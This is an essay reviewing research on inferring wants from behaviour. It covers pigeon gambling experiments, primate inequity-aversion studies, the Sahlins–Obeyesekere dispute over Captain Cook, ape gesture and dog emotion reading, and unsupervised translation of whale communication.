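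In *Suboptimal Choice by Pigeons* (2010), Stagner and Zentall kept the reward the same size and varied the chance of getting it. Pigeons preferred a 20% chance of food to a 50% chance, provided that the signals for the 20% option revealed whether food was coming and the signals for the 50% option did not. This counts against the view that pigeons love large meals enough to take risks for them, which an observer who assumed noisy rationality might conclude from other experiments.

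In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) gave pigeons two options and varied how often one of them produced a reliable signal for food. At first, that option led to the signal half the time and to a blackout otherwise, while the other always led to a signal with a 50% chance of food. The pigeons strongly preferred the option with the reliable signal. They still preferred it when the signal came only 12.5% of the time, though this meant giving up three quarters of the food they could have had. They seemed to respond to how reliable the signal was and to take little account of how rarely it came.

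The pigeons may want food and misjudge how to get it, or they may value good news for its own sake, in which case they are making no mistake. Both explanations fit the choices described here, but a keeper who wanted to help the birds would remove the gamble only if the first were true. Zentall and Stagner treat the pigeons' choice as a mistake and compare it to human gambling. I think they are probably right, because a hungry bird needs food more than news. In the wild, a bird that learns there is no food in one place can look elsewhere, so it may do well to favour clear signals, but in the laboratory it has to wait for the next trial.

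An interpreter who learned about this bias in pigeons and then allowed for it in rats would misinterpret the rats' choices. *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* reports that pigeons and starlings strongly prefer the 20% option under conditions in which most studies find that rats choose the 50% option. A sample of human gamblers chose more like the pigeons, although humans are much more closely related to rats. Interpreters may therefore have to make and test assumptions about an animal's errors separately for each species.

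### Unequal pay

In the experiments with hens and mink, what the animal chose mattered much more than why. Researchers have had far more trouble when they want to know the reason for a choice.

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, Brosnan and de Waal (2003) trained brown capuchins, South American monkeys that readily share food, to exchange a token for something to eat. Two monkeys sat side by side and took turns. When both received cucumber, exchanges failed less than 5% of the time. When one monkey saw its partner receive a grape, which capuchins much prefer, it often kept the token or refused the cucumber. It did so more often if the partner got the grape without exchanging a token. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys objected to unequal treatment. The main results came from five females, since males in preliminary tests had not reacted this way.

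Brosnan and de Waal included a control in which a monkey was alone and saw a grape placed where its partner would have sat. The monkeys refused the cucumber on 49% of these trials, compared with 43% when a partner got the grape. Fletcher (2008), in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, recounts Clive Wynne's objection based on this control. Unfairness requires someone else to receive the better food, so the monkeys might simply have wanted the grape they saw and found cucumber disappointing by comparison. Brosnan and de Waal had considered this explanation and answered, in a passage reproduced in Decision Science News' *Nonhuman primates discovered to have a sense of fairness*, that a monkey that had received only cucumber during the test had no reason to expect anything else.

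It was also unclear what an animal would achieve by refusing. Researchers often study fairness in people with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both equal with nothing. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, points out that refusal in the animal experiments increases inequality, because the partner keeps the grape while the animal that refuses gives up even the cucumber.

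Fletcher let seven male capuchins choose between two drawers. Each drawer gave the chooser one piece of food, but one also gave a partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. With a partner present, the monkeys chose the equal option more often than chance would predict, and with no partner they showed no preference. Six of the seven showed this pattern, though it was statistically significant in only one monkey tested individually. Disappointment at not getting better food cannot explain the result, since the chooser's own reward never varied. But a monkey that wanted its partner to have less would also have chosen the equal drawer. To separate fairness from spite, the experiment would have needed a drawer that gave the partner nothing.

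### Testing for disappointment

Other researchers proposed more exact versions of the disappointment theory. A monkey might expect a grape merely because it sees one, or it might be frustrated to get cucumber after receiving grapes when it played the partner's part. Roma and colleagues found low refusal rates in capuchins that never switched parts. Brosnan and de Waal re-analysed some of their data and found no sign that earlier grapes had mattered, and a larger experiment by van Wolkenten and colleagues again supported the unfairness explanation. Supporters of that explanation also dismissed several contrary results because the animals had not had to work for their food.

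In 2017, Engelmann and colleagues proposed that the animals were disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them something better but did not. They tested nine chimpanzees, varying whether a person or a machine supplied the food and whether the chimpanzee had a partner or was alone. In every case, the better food went to the partner or to the partner's empty place.

Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 12 macaques in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, and Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) ran one on six bonobos in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. The table compares the animals' refusal rates with each theory's predictions.

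| | Person, with partner | Person, alone | Machine, with partner | Machine, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if they mind unfairness | High | Low | High | Low |
| Predicted if they expect the food they see | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Predicted if the person disappoints them | High | High | Low | Low |
| Chimpanzees | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Macaques (median) | 16.7% | 25% | 0% | 4.2% |
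| Bonobos | Lower | Lower | Highest | Lower |

The idea that the animals were disappointed in a person fits the chimpanzees' and macaques' behaviour fairly well, and if anything they refused food less when they had a partner. But the macaques hardly ever refused when their partner received the same poor food, even though a person was supplying it and better food was in view. Titchener and colleagues concluded that more than one thing was affecting their behaviour.

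The bonobos' behaviour fits none of the theories. If they minded unfairness, they should also have refused often when a person gave their partner better food, as they did in another experiment by the same researchers. In that experiment, which combined new results with older data on bonobos, the odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. Radovanović and colleagues cautiously favour unfairness, but admit that they have no plausible explanation for the difference. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, so individual temperament may explain much of the result.

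The older data came from an experiment that had found no aversion to unequal rewards in bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans taken together. The aversion appeared only when Radovanović and colleagues analysed the bonobos separately. When researchers pool their animals, they have to decide which kind each one belongs to, as Lewis's interpreter had to do with Karl.

### Sixty thousand trials

*Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, a 2019 review, lists reports of inequity aversion in capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs, but most such experiments used few animals. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, asked for the original data from 30 studies and obtained them from 23. This gave them 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species.

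The odds of refusal were about 29% higher in trials where a partner got a better deal than in all the others, but chance could account for this. When the animal had seen better food, whoever got it, the odds were about 67% higher, which chance would explain less easily. Among only the trials with better food in view, the best estimate was that a partner getting the better deal made no further difference.

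That estimate is less precise than the size of the data set suggests. If animals refuse 20% of the time when better food is merely in view, the results are compatible with a refusal rate of about 14% to 26% when a partner is better off. For capuchins, the species in which the dispute began, only three studies with 30 animals could be used in this comparison, and the range is about 18% to 36%. These figures are easily compatible with a moderate dislike of unequal rewards in capuchins.

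Ritov and colleagues acknowledge that some species may object to unfairness in other settings. They had to leave out experiments with dogs, which often show an effect, because those usually count how many commands a dog obeys and not whether it accepts a reward. They find unfairness a demanding interpretation because an animal protesting against it would have to track what both animals receive, compare the two, and realise that the experimenter could have treated them alike. People in equivalent experiments do react to a partner's better pay, beyond what their own disappointment explains. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) suggest that our ancestors first had expectations about how particular companions should treat them, and that these later developed into expectations of fairness.

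More than twenty years of data have therefore narrowed the dispute without ending it. Much of that data could not have ended it, because an animal that sees its partner get a grape also sees the grape itself, usually in the hand of a person who could have given it to another animal. Only two of the 23 studies, with 21 animals between them, compared a person with a machine. These two did more to separate the theories than any number of repetitions of the original experiment could have.

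The right remedy also depends on which theory is correct. If the monkeys object to unfairness, the keeper should give them all the same food. If the sight of grapes upsets them, keeping the grapes out of view would be enough. If they are disappointed in the keeper, a machine could hand out the cucumber.

### Which wants an experiment can reach

The four assumptions behind choice tests worked well for floors, litter and water, because a researcher can put these behind a door, an animal can try them as often as it likes, and their benefits are immediate. A hen cannot choose a cage for its effect on her bones in a year's time, because she cannot feel that effect when she enters it. Her preference for a cage is therefore poor evidence of what she would choose if she knew how it would affect her bones.

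Researchers can partly make up for this by watching for longer and by measuring something besides choice. *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens’ startle responses* describes hens that lived for 60 days in large pens with perches, platforms, sand and peat, each joined to a small plain pen. Throughout that time, researchers recorded every half hour which of the two pens the hens were in. Hens in the enriched pens startled much less at sudden events than hens that had only a plain pen. But the groups differed little in a test of whether they took an ambiguous signal as good or bad news, which many researchers use as a sign of mood. Researchers who use such measures to check a preference therefore have to decide which to trust when the results disagree.

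Interpreting a want that includes a reason, such as a wish for fair treatment, requires more than the four assumptions. It also requires assumptions about what the animal notices, remembers and compares, and researchers had to add their own in each experiment on unequal rewards.

Even the successful experiments relied on knowledge beyond the four assumptions. Mason and colleagues built a pool because people had watched wild mink swim, and Dawkins offered litter because hens were known to scratch and bathe in it. The mink could rank only the seven compartments they were given. Humans share hunger, fatigue and a need for rest with mink and hens, and could guess much else about what these animals want from their wild relatives. A researcher who knew nothing about how a species lives could make the same four assumptions but would not know which options to offer.

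## Fieldwork with people and animals

The optimistic view is that long observation settles whatever a few assumptions leave undecided. Anthropologists have more experience of long observation than almost anyone, but they study their own species.

### Living among the people one studies

In *participant observation*, an anthropologist lives in a community, often for a year or more, learns its language and joins in its work, meals and ceremonies. Armstrong argues that the method works because the anthropologist uses her human understanding of other minds. Without it, she would not know when people were likely to be honest with her, or even what their words meant to them.

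In a hypothetical village, polite guests refuse food twice and accept it the third time. A visitor with a questionnaire asks the guests whether they are hungry, and they say no. An anthropologist who eats with them every week notices that they accept the third offer and then eat a great deal. She guesses that they were hungry all along and were being polite, perhaps because she knows the same custom from her own family. An observer unfamiliar with politeness might conclude that humans become hungry when a host asks them three times. That theory fits everything the observer has seen. Similarly, the theory that an ant wants only the sugar within an inch of its head fits everything an observer has seen the ant do.

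Taking part also lets the villagers correct her. If she accepts the first offer and the whole room laughs, she knows at once that she has made a mistake, and she can tell from the kind of laugh roughly how bad it was. An alien at the same table would hear the laugh but would have to find out separately whether it meant approval or alarm. After more years in the village, the alien might well find a pattern in the laughs, but it would still have to interpret the pattern.

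Even between humans, long fieldwork can leave open what people are trying to do. Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s and wrote a classic book about their witchcraft and magic. Lukes (2000) recalls in *Different cultures, different rationalities?* that Evans-Pritchard found 22 reasons why the Azande do not notice that their magic is futile. The philosopher Peter Winch, who worked from the same book, thought this missed the point of the magic. He suggested that a Zande rite for the crops may express an attitude to the uncertainty of harvests and need not be an attempt to control them.

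On the first account, the Azande want a good harvest and go about it badly. On the second, they want a way of living with bad luck, and the rite provides one. Better seed would give them what they want from the rite only if the first account is right.

### How the Hawaiians received Captain Cook

The anthropologists Marshall Sahlins and Gananath Obeyesekere had a longer and angrier dispute over much the same historical records. The British explorer James Cook arrived off the island of Hawaii with two ships in late 1778, during the Makahiki, a festival in which the god Lono returns from a land across the sea and priests carry his image clockwise round the island. Cook's ships happened to sail round the island clockwise too. When he landed, priests wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms like those of the god's image and fed him pig.

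The British left, but a mast failed and they had to come back. This time the islanders were hostile, and some stole one of the ships' boats. Cook went ashore to take the king hostage. A crowd of two or three thousand gathered, and the Hawaiians killed Cook.

Sahlins held that the Hawaiians took Captain Cook for a living form of the god Lono. Obeyesekere disagreed, arguing that they honoured Cook as a chief and gave him the name Lono, and that Europeans made up the story that they thought he was a god.

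Obeyesekere assumed that people everywhere have what he called practical rationality, meaning that they think a problem over and judge it by practical criteria. He thought this capacity came from our shared biology, and found it hard to see how anyone could manage an economy or fight a war without it. Sahlins replied that Obeyesekere was mistaking one Western idea of reason for reason itself. His slogan was "different cultures, different rationalities", and he wanted to place each event within Hawaiian ideas about gods, chiefs and nature before judging it. The table shows how these starting points affected the details. Most of it follows Lukes, and the entry on the mast draws on a review in Times Higher Education.

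| What the records describe | Obeyesekere | Sahlins |
|---|---|---|
| Priests wrap Cook in cloth and hold out his arms | They are installing him as a chief | They are welcoming the god and making Cook look like his image |
| Cook comes from Britain and speaks no Hawaiian | Anyone could see that he was not a Polynesian god | Lono is foreign, and gods come from beyond the horizon |
| He returns with a damaged mast | Experienced sailors would understand that he needed repairs | The god has come back out of season and threatens the king |
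| The Hawaiians kill him | Supplying two ships had used up their food | The killing completes the ritual that began with the welcome |
| British journals report that they thought him divine | The writers were repeating a European myth | The writers were reporting what Hawaiians said and did |
| Later Hawaiian histories agree | Missionaries had influenced the authors | The authors preserved a Hawaiian tradition |

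Obeyesekere often argued that some Hawaiian belief was "hard to accept" or "quite improbable". Sahlins complained that Obeyesekere was putting our good sense in place of the Hawaiians'.

The complaint seems fair, because practical rationality alone does not lead to Obeyesekere's conclusion. Someone who believes that gods can take human form, and that one of them arrives by sea at a certain time of year, could weigh the evidence about Cook carefully and decide that he was Lono. To rule this out, Obeyesekere also has to assume that the Hawaiians' beliefs about gods were fairly close to his own. Lukes compares Obeyesekere's approach to Davidson's principle of charity.

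### Which evidence made a difference

Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, observes that neither Obeyesekere nor Sahlins could persuade the other, however much evidence he produced. Their disagreement about reason had become one about which sources to believe. Obeyesekere examined each source for bias, and with some reason. One of Cook's officers, for example, gave an official account that differs from the journal he kept on board. Sahlins preferred to compare many sources and see where they agreed, citing five, for instance, on the role of Cook's bones in later festivals. But agreement counts for less if the writers had all absorbed the same European story, as Obeyesekere suspected.

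British reports from elsewhere in Polynesia provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's view of reason. If European sailors carried a myth that islanders took them for gods, they should have reported such beliefs in many places. Both men agreed that the British reported no such belief about Cook anywhere else in Polynesia. Borofsky considers this a basic contradiction in Obeyesekere's argument. He also notes that Obeyesekere dismissed some accounts as unreliable and then relied on them a few pages later.

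Borofsky read 29 reviews of Obeyesekere's book, most of them favourable, and found that none raised the point about the rest of Polynesia. He suspects that reviewers who did not know the documents trusted the argument because it fitted their own outlook. He thinks scholars should ask which account best matches how Hawaiians and Britons understood events at the time, not whether it makes sense to a modern reader. An interpreter who relies on charity will find that advice hard to follow, because she has little to judge an account by except whether it makes sense to her.

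The question of whether Hawaiians saw Cook as a chief or a god may also have been flawed. Valerio Valeri, another specialist on Hawaii, saw no contradiction between the two. High-ranking Hawaiian chiefs could have divine qualities, so only someone who brings in an idea of divinity from elsewhere has to choose. Obeyesekere himself allowed that Hawaiians might have seen something divine in such chiefs. Many Hawaiians might therefore have accepted both answers, and two scholars could spend years on the evidence for each without noticing this.

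Lukes sides with Sahlins on method and with Obeyesekere on reason. He had once recommended Davidson's approach to anthropologists, and says that reading Obeyesekere convinced him he had been wrong. But he points out that Sahlins also needs a common standard of reason. In Sahlins's account, the Hawaiians notice the season, the route of the ships and the look of the man in the cloth, and draw a conclusion, so they must recognise things and reason about them much as anyone else does.

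This modest assumption left open what the Hawaiians believed, so that question could be settled from the records as far as possible. Obeyesekere went wrong by adding a stronger assumption, that the Hawaiians would find absurd what he found absurd. People interpreting another species could perhaps keep the modest assumption, though it is less certain that an ant draws conclusions at all.

The answer also affects what we should say the Hawaiians wanted. If Obeyesekere is right, Cook might have repaired his mast in peace by bringing his own food, but if Sahlins is right, he would have done better to wait for the next festival. We also can't infer what ordinary people wanted from the gifts they brought him. Sahlins accepted that the priests and chiefs could make everyone contribute, whatever they privately thought of Cook.

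### Reading apes

All of these scholars could at least assume they were dealing with human beings. Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested whether people can understand the gestures of our closest living relatives. They posted short videos online, each showing a single gesture by a chimpanzee or bonobo, with everything before and after it cut out. They excluded anyone who had worked with primates. Each person watched 20 videos and chose the meaning of each gesture from four options, such as "Groom me" or "Climb on my back".

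Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Among the 5,656 people whose answers the researchers analysed, those who saw only the videos were right 52.1% of the time, and those who also read a line about the situation were right 57.3%. This difference was at best marginal after the researchers allowed for other factors. People did better than chance on nine of the ten gestures. The exception was shaking an object, which apes use to ask for sex, to ask for grooming and to tell another ape to move away.

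To score these answers, the researchers needed to know what the apes had meant by their gestures. Since apes cannot explain them, the researchers relied on what they call the *apparently satisfactory outcome*, the response from another ape that makes the first one stop gesturing. If a chimpanzee scratches itself loudly until its companion starts to groom it, and then stops, they conclude that the scratch meant "Groom me". *Bonobo and chimpanzee gestures overlap extensively in meaning*, by Graham, Hobaiter and colleagues (2018), used this method to work out what bonobos mean. *Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures* describes an earlier study in which researchers recorded 39 hand flings by five wild chimpanzees and interpreted 73% of them as "Move away" and the rest as "Stop that".

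The method assumes that an ape stops gesturing because it got what it wanted, though it might instead have given up or lost interest. In that case, it would stop after all sorts of responses, but for many gestures apes stop after the same response at least 80% of the time. Repeated observation therefore supports the assumption quite well, without proving it. The scoring also depends on what apes do, not on what a gesture looks like to a human, so the volunteers were not just agreeing with other people's impressions.

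Offering four options made the task easier, because recognising "Groom me" in a list is simpler than thinking of it. The researchers also used only common gestures whose meanings they had already identified. If apes have a gesture for something no human has ever wanted to say, it could not have appeared in this test.

Graham and Hobaiter do not know why people did so well. Humans may have inherited an understanding of these gestures from an ancestor they share with chimpanzees and bonobos. Or they may work out the meanings for themselves, because they have similar bodies and social goals and because some gestures resemble the action they ask for. For example, an ape that wants another to move may give it a push in the intended direction. On either explanation, people rely on a great deal that nobody taught them for the task, and an observer with a body like an octopus's would lack much of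 it.

### Reading dogs

People have far more experience of dogs than of bonobos. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne tested how well people judge a dog's mood. According to Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025), they filmed a dog in situations they expected it to like, such as seeing its leash, and in others they expected it to dislike, such as seeing a vacuum cleaner. They showed people some clips that included the whole scene and others that showed only the dog.

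Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that people could tell good situations from bad ones when they saw the whole scene, but their average ratings did not distinguish the two when they saw only the dog.

In a second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne edited the films so that the dog seemed to be reacting to something it had not seen. When a vacuum cleaner appeared beside the dog, people thought it was agitated. When a leash appeared beside the same dog doing the same thing, they thought it was happy and calm. Most said they had based their judgement on the dog's behaviour.

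Judging a dog's feelings by its situation makes some sense, since most dogs presumably like going for walks. It is a rough form of charity, in which the observer works out how the dog ought to feel and assumes that it does. It fails when the observer doesn't know what is causing the dog's feeling. A dog with a sore hip may be miserable at the sight of its leash, and an owner who doesn't know about the hip may assume the dog is happy to be going for a walk.

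Molinaro and Wynne did not measure what the dog felt, so their results do not show how often people are wrong. They too judged the dog's mood partly by its situation when they sorted the scenes into good and bad. If the dog didn't mind the vacuum cleaner, viewers who saw no distress were right. The second experiment avoids this problem because the dog's behaviour was the same in both clips, but viewers' answers differed.

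### Relatedness and familiarity

The two sets of results suggest that being related to a species helps an interpreter more than being familiar with it. People who knew nothing about ape gestures scored twice as high as chance. Faunalytics reports that people with more experience of dogs were less likely than others to identify the dog's bad moods.

The comparison is loose. Graham and Hobaiter asked what a gesture was for, while Molinaro and Wynne asked how an animal felt. Apes gesture to be understood, but a dog may show a mood without trying to communicate it. Volunteers chose from a list in the ape test and gave a rating in the dog test. People who like dogs may also spend more time with them and prefer to think of them as happy, in which case experience did not cause the errors.

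Someone could live with dogs for decades without getting better at interpreting them, because an owner who decides that a dog is enjoying itself seldom finds out whether that was right. The dog comes along on the walk either way, and the owner counts it as another happy walk. Owners would learn more from experience if something independent of their impressions, such as a vet's examination, regularly showed which guesses were wrong. Being closely related to a species helps from the first day because it supplies assumptions that are roughly true, but it is not a safe guide by itself. In the experiments on poor gambles, human gamblers chose more like pigeons than like rats, although humans are much more closely related to rats.

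### Translating without a dictionary

A reader of Armstrong's post cited humpback whales as a reason for pessimism. Their songs can last for days, and people still do not really understand them after decades of study. But until recently nobody had both decades of recordings and a powerful computer, and there is a mathematical argument that the two together could be enough to understand the songs.

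In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) consider an observer who has many recordings of an animal's messages but no examples of correct translations. To define success, they imagine a mermaid fluent in English and the language of sperm whales. The observer wants a program that translates as the mermaid would. Some messages may have no English equivalent, and the mermaid might have to translate these loosely, for example as "something about echolocation".

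They illustrate the idea with Welsh. Suppose an observer who knows no Welsh hears three sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The observer knows some facts about the sea, including that sharks eat sharks and salmon, and that salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably has to do with eating. Only one sentence repeats a word, and only sharks in this list eat their own kind, so "siarc" must be shark. Then "eog", which sharks also eat, must be salmon, and "bennog" must be herring. The observer has reached a roughly correct translation without a dictionary or anyone to ask.

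The general method is to consider every translator in some family and choose the one whose translations are most plausible taken together. A wrong translator may produce some plausible sentences, but over many messages it should also produce implausible ones. Suppose it translates the whale word for "reef" as "ocean basin". A whale then seems to report that there were a lot of turtles at the ocean basin, which is unlikely, because turtles do not live that deep. Mistranslating "turtles" as well could hide the mistake, but it would make every other message about turtles wrong.

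### What the method requires

The first requirement is a language complex enough to expose wrong translations. In one of their two mathematical models, a language consists of statements that link pairs of things, like the sentences about fish. They proved that with 99% probability the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

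Here *n* is the number of things that English has words for, *r* is the number that the whales have words for, and *m* is the number of recorded messages. The complexity of the language is measured by *d*, the average number of links for each thing. The common ground between whales and humans is α, which is 1 if they agree about every link and 0 if they agree only by chance.

Only the second term depends on the number of recordings, and it falls to a tenth of its size with 100 times as many. If each term contributes 10 percentage points to the limit on the error, recording 100 times as many messages would lower the limit from 20 points to 11. Only more common ground or a more complex language could bring it below 10. Goldwasser and colleagues expect few ambiguities to remain when *d* is much larger than 1/α², which means well over 4 links for each thing if α is 0.5, and well over 100 if α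 is 0.1.

This is the most precise support for the hopeful view, because an interpreter can make up for a weak assumption with rich enough data. But the data can only be as rich as the creature's language. Whales may have a great deal to say to one another, whereas a species with a dozen alarm calls would leave many translations equally plausible however long the interpreter listened.

Their other model doesn't require the language to have any structure, but humans and whales must agree that certain messages are nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The observer rules out any translator that produces such messages. This works only if a description of the translator is short compared with the whole language. A translator of unlimited length could list a sensible English sentence for every recording, and no evidence would count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof includes a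 similar planner, which produces the observed behaviour whatever the creature wants.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages. In tests of the first model, the program typically had to match nine unknown words to ten known ones, which allows more than 3.6 million possible dictionaries. It translated more accurately when the unknown language had more words. These tests confirm the mathematics, but the researchers generated the languages from the models used in their proofs, which they say are not meant to describe natural language accurately.

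### A prior sense of what is plausible

Second, the observer must already have some idea of which messages are plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *broad prior* and suggest getting it from a language model trained on human writing, perhaps with a description of whales added. One such model assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". Using it as the prior would therefore favour translations in which whale calves feed from their mothers.

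This closely resembles Davidson's principle of charity. His interpreter assumes that strangers mostly believe what she believes, while the program relies on whales mostly saying what a well-read human would expect a whale to say. The program can work with less agreement than Davidson required, because a complex language can make up for limited common ground. The true translations only have to be possible under the prior and, on the whole, fit it better than false ones.

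The program also shares a weakness of the principle of charity, which is that it favors translations that seem plausible to the interpreter. If an eighteenth-century Hawaiian had reported that the god had arrived in two ships, a program with Obeyesekere's sense of what is plausible would have tended to translate the word for "god" as "chief". One odd message would have little effect, because the word's translation also has to fit all the other messages. But the program could easily mistranslate messages on a subject about which whales regularly say things humans would not expect, and people may most want to understand those messages.

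### Checking a translator without asking the animals

A language model can produce a fluent translation that is unrelated to what the animal communicated, so an observer needs more than fluency to tell whether a translator works. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that needs only the translations. The program translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated conversation with a version whose turns are in random order and picks the one that makes more sense. If the translations are made up, the judge should pick the original order only about half the time.

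In one invented example, a young whale asks its mother to dive soon. She answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the calf says it was fifty, and she promises to dive after ten more. The conversation makes much less sense in another order. But if a herd of cows keeps calling "I'm here. Where are you?", the order makes no difference, and even a perfect translator would score 50% on the test. The test can therefore fail with a simple system of signals, which would be hard to translate in the first place.

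Paradise and colleagues tried the test on languages for which they could check the answers. Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little written material online, and one of them, GPT-5, also judged the order of the paragraphs. The researchers compared the results with scores based on the English versions of the articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.54 for single translations and 0.96 when the researchers averaged each translator's scores. For ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be unlike human ones, it was 0.78. The test thus ranks translators well, at least when the texts express human meanings, as they did even in the invented languages.

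A translator can pass a test of whether its output makes the most sense in the original order and still be wrong. Paradise and colleagues give the example of messages that each begin with a higher number than the last. A translator that translated only the numbers correctly would get a perfect score, though anyone who read its output would notice the errors. A consistent mistake about one word could be harder to spot. If the program wrote "sleep" wherever a calf said "dive", the calf's conversation with its mother would still make the most sense in its original order, but the calf would seem to want to rest when it wanted to dive. Other conversations might expose the error, for instance if they showed the whales returning with squid after what the program had translated as sleep.

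Many biologists would instead play recorded calls to the animals and see how they respond. Paradise and colleagues object that this can harm the animals. Male sperm whales broke off their feeding dives and gathered together when researchers played them killer whale calls. Playing calls can also change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. For example, marmosets that heard friendly calls every day became friendlier for a while.

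They also calculate that experiments may be poor value at first. Suppose that recording one message costs 1/2,400 as much as running one experiment. Even if each experiment eliminates half of the remaining translators, an observer who only listens could come within about 0.05 of the experimenter's result, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a quarter of the cost.

This scale measures how well the translations fit the researchers' criterion, which may be only plausibility. The calculation shows that listening is an efficient way to find the best-fitting translator, which need not be the correct one. Paradise and colleagues add that experiments may be more useful for fine distinctions and for questions about what would happen in other circumstances. Questions about wants are often of the second kind. In October 2025, Paradise and colleagues still considered even rough translation of animal communication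 out of reach.

### From messages to wants

Goldwasser and colleagues raise the troubling possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. The alien who trusted emotional speech was in much the same position, though she had no translator. She understood people's words but was mistaken about when they meant them.

So even a correct translation of a whale's message would not show what the whale wanted. Suppose a calf says "Let's dive soon". It may be hungry, or it may only want its mother to answer. Calves may also say this out of habit, just as the village guests say they are not hungry. The prior is little help in choosing between these explanations, because the message is equally plausible under all of them.

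An observer could borrow the method researchers use with apes and note what makes the calf stop calling. If it stops when the dive begins, it probably wanted to dive. If it stops as soon as its mother replies, it may only have wanted her attention, or it may have believed her promise and started counting the ten breaths.
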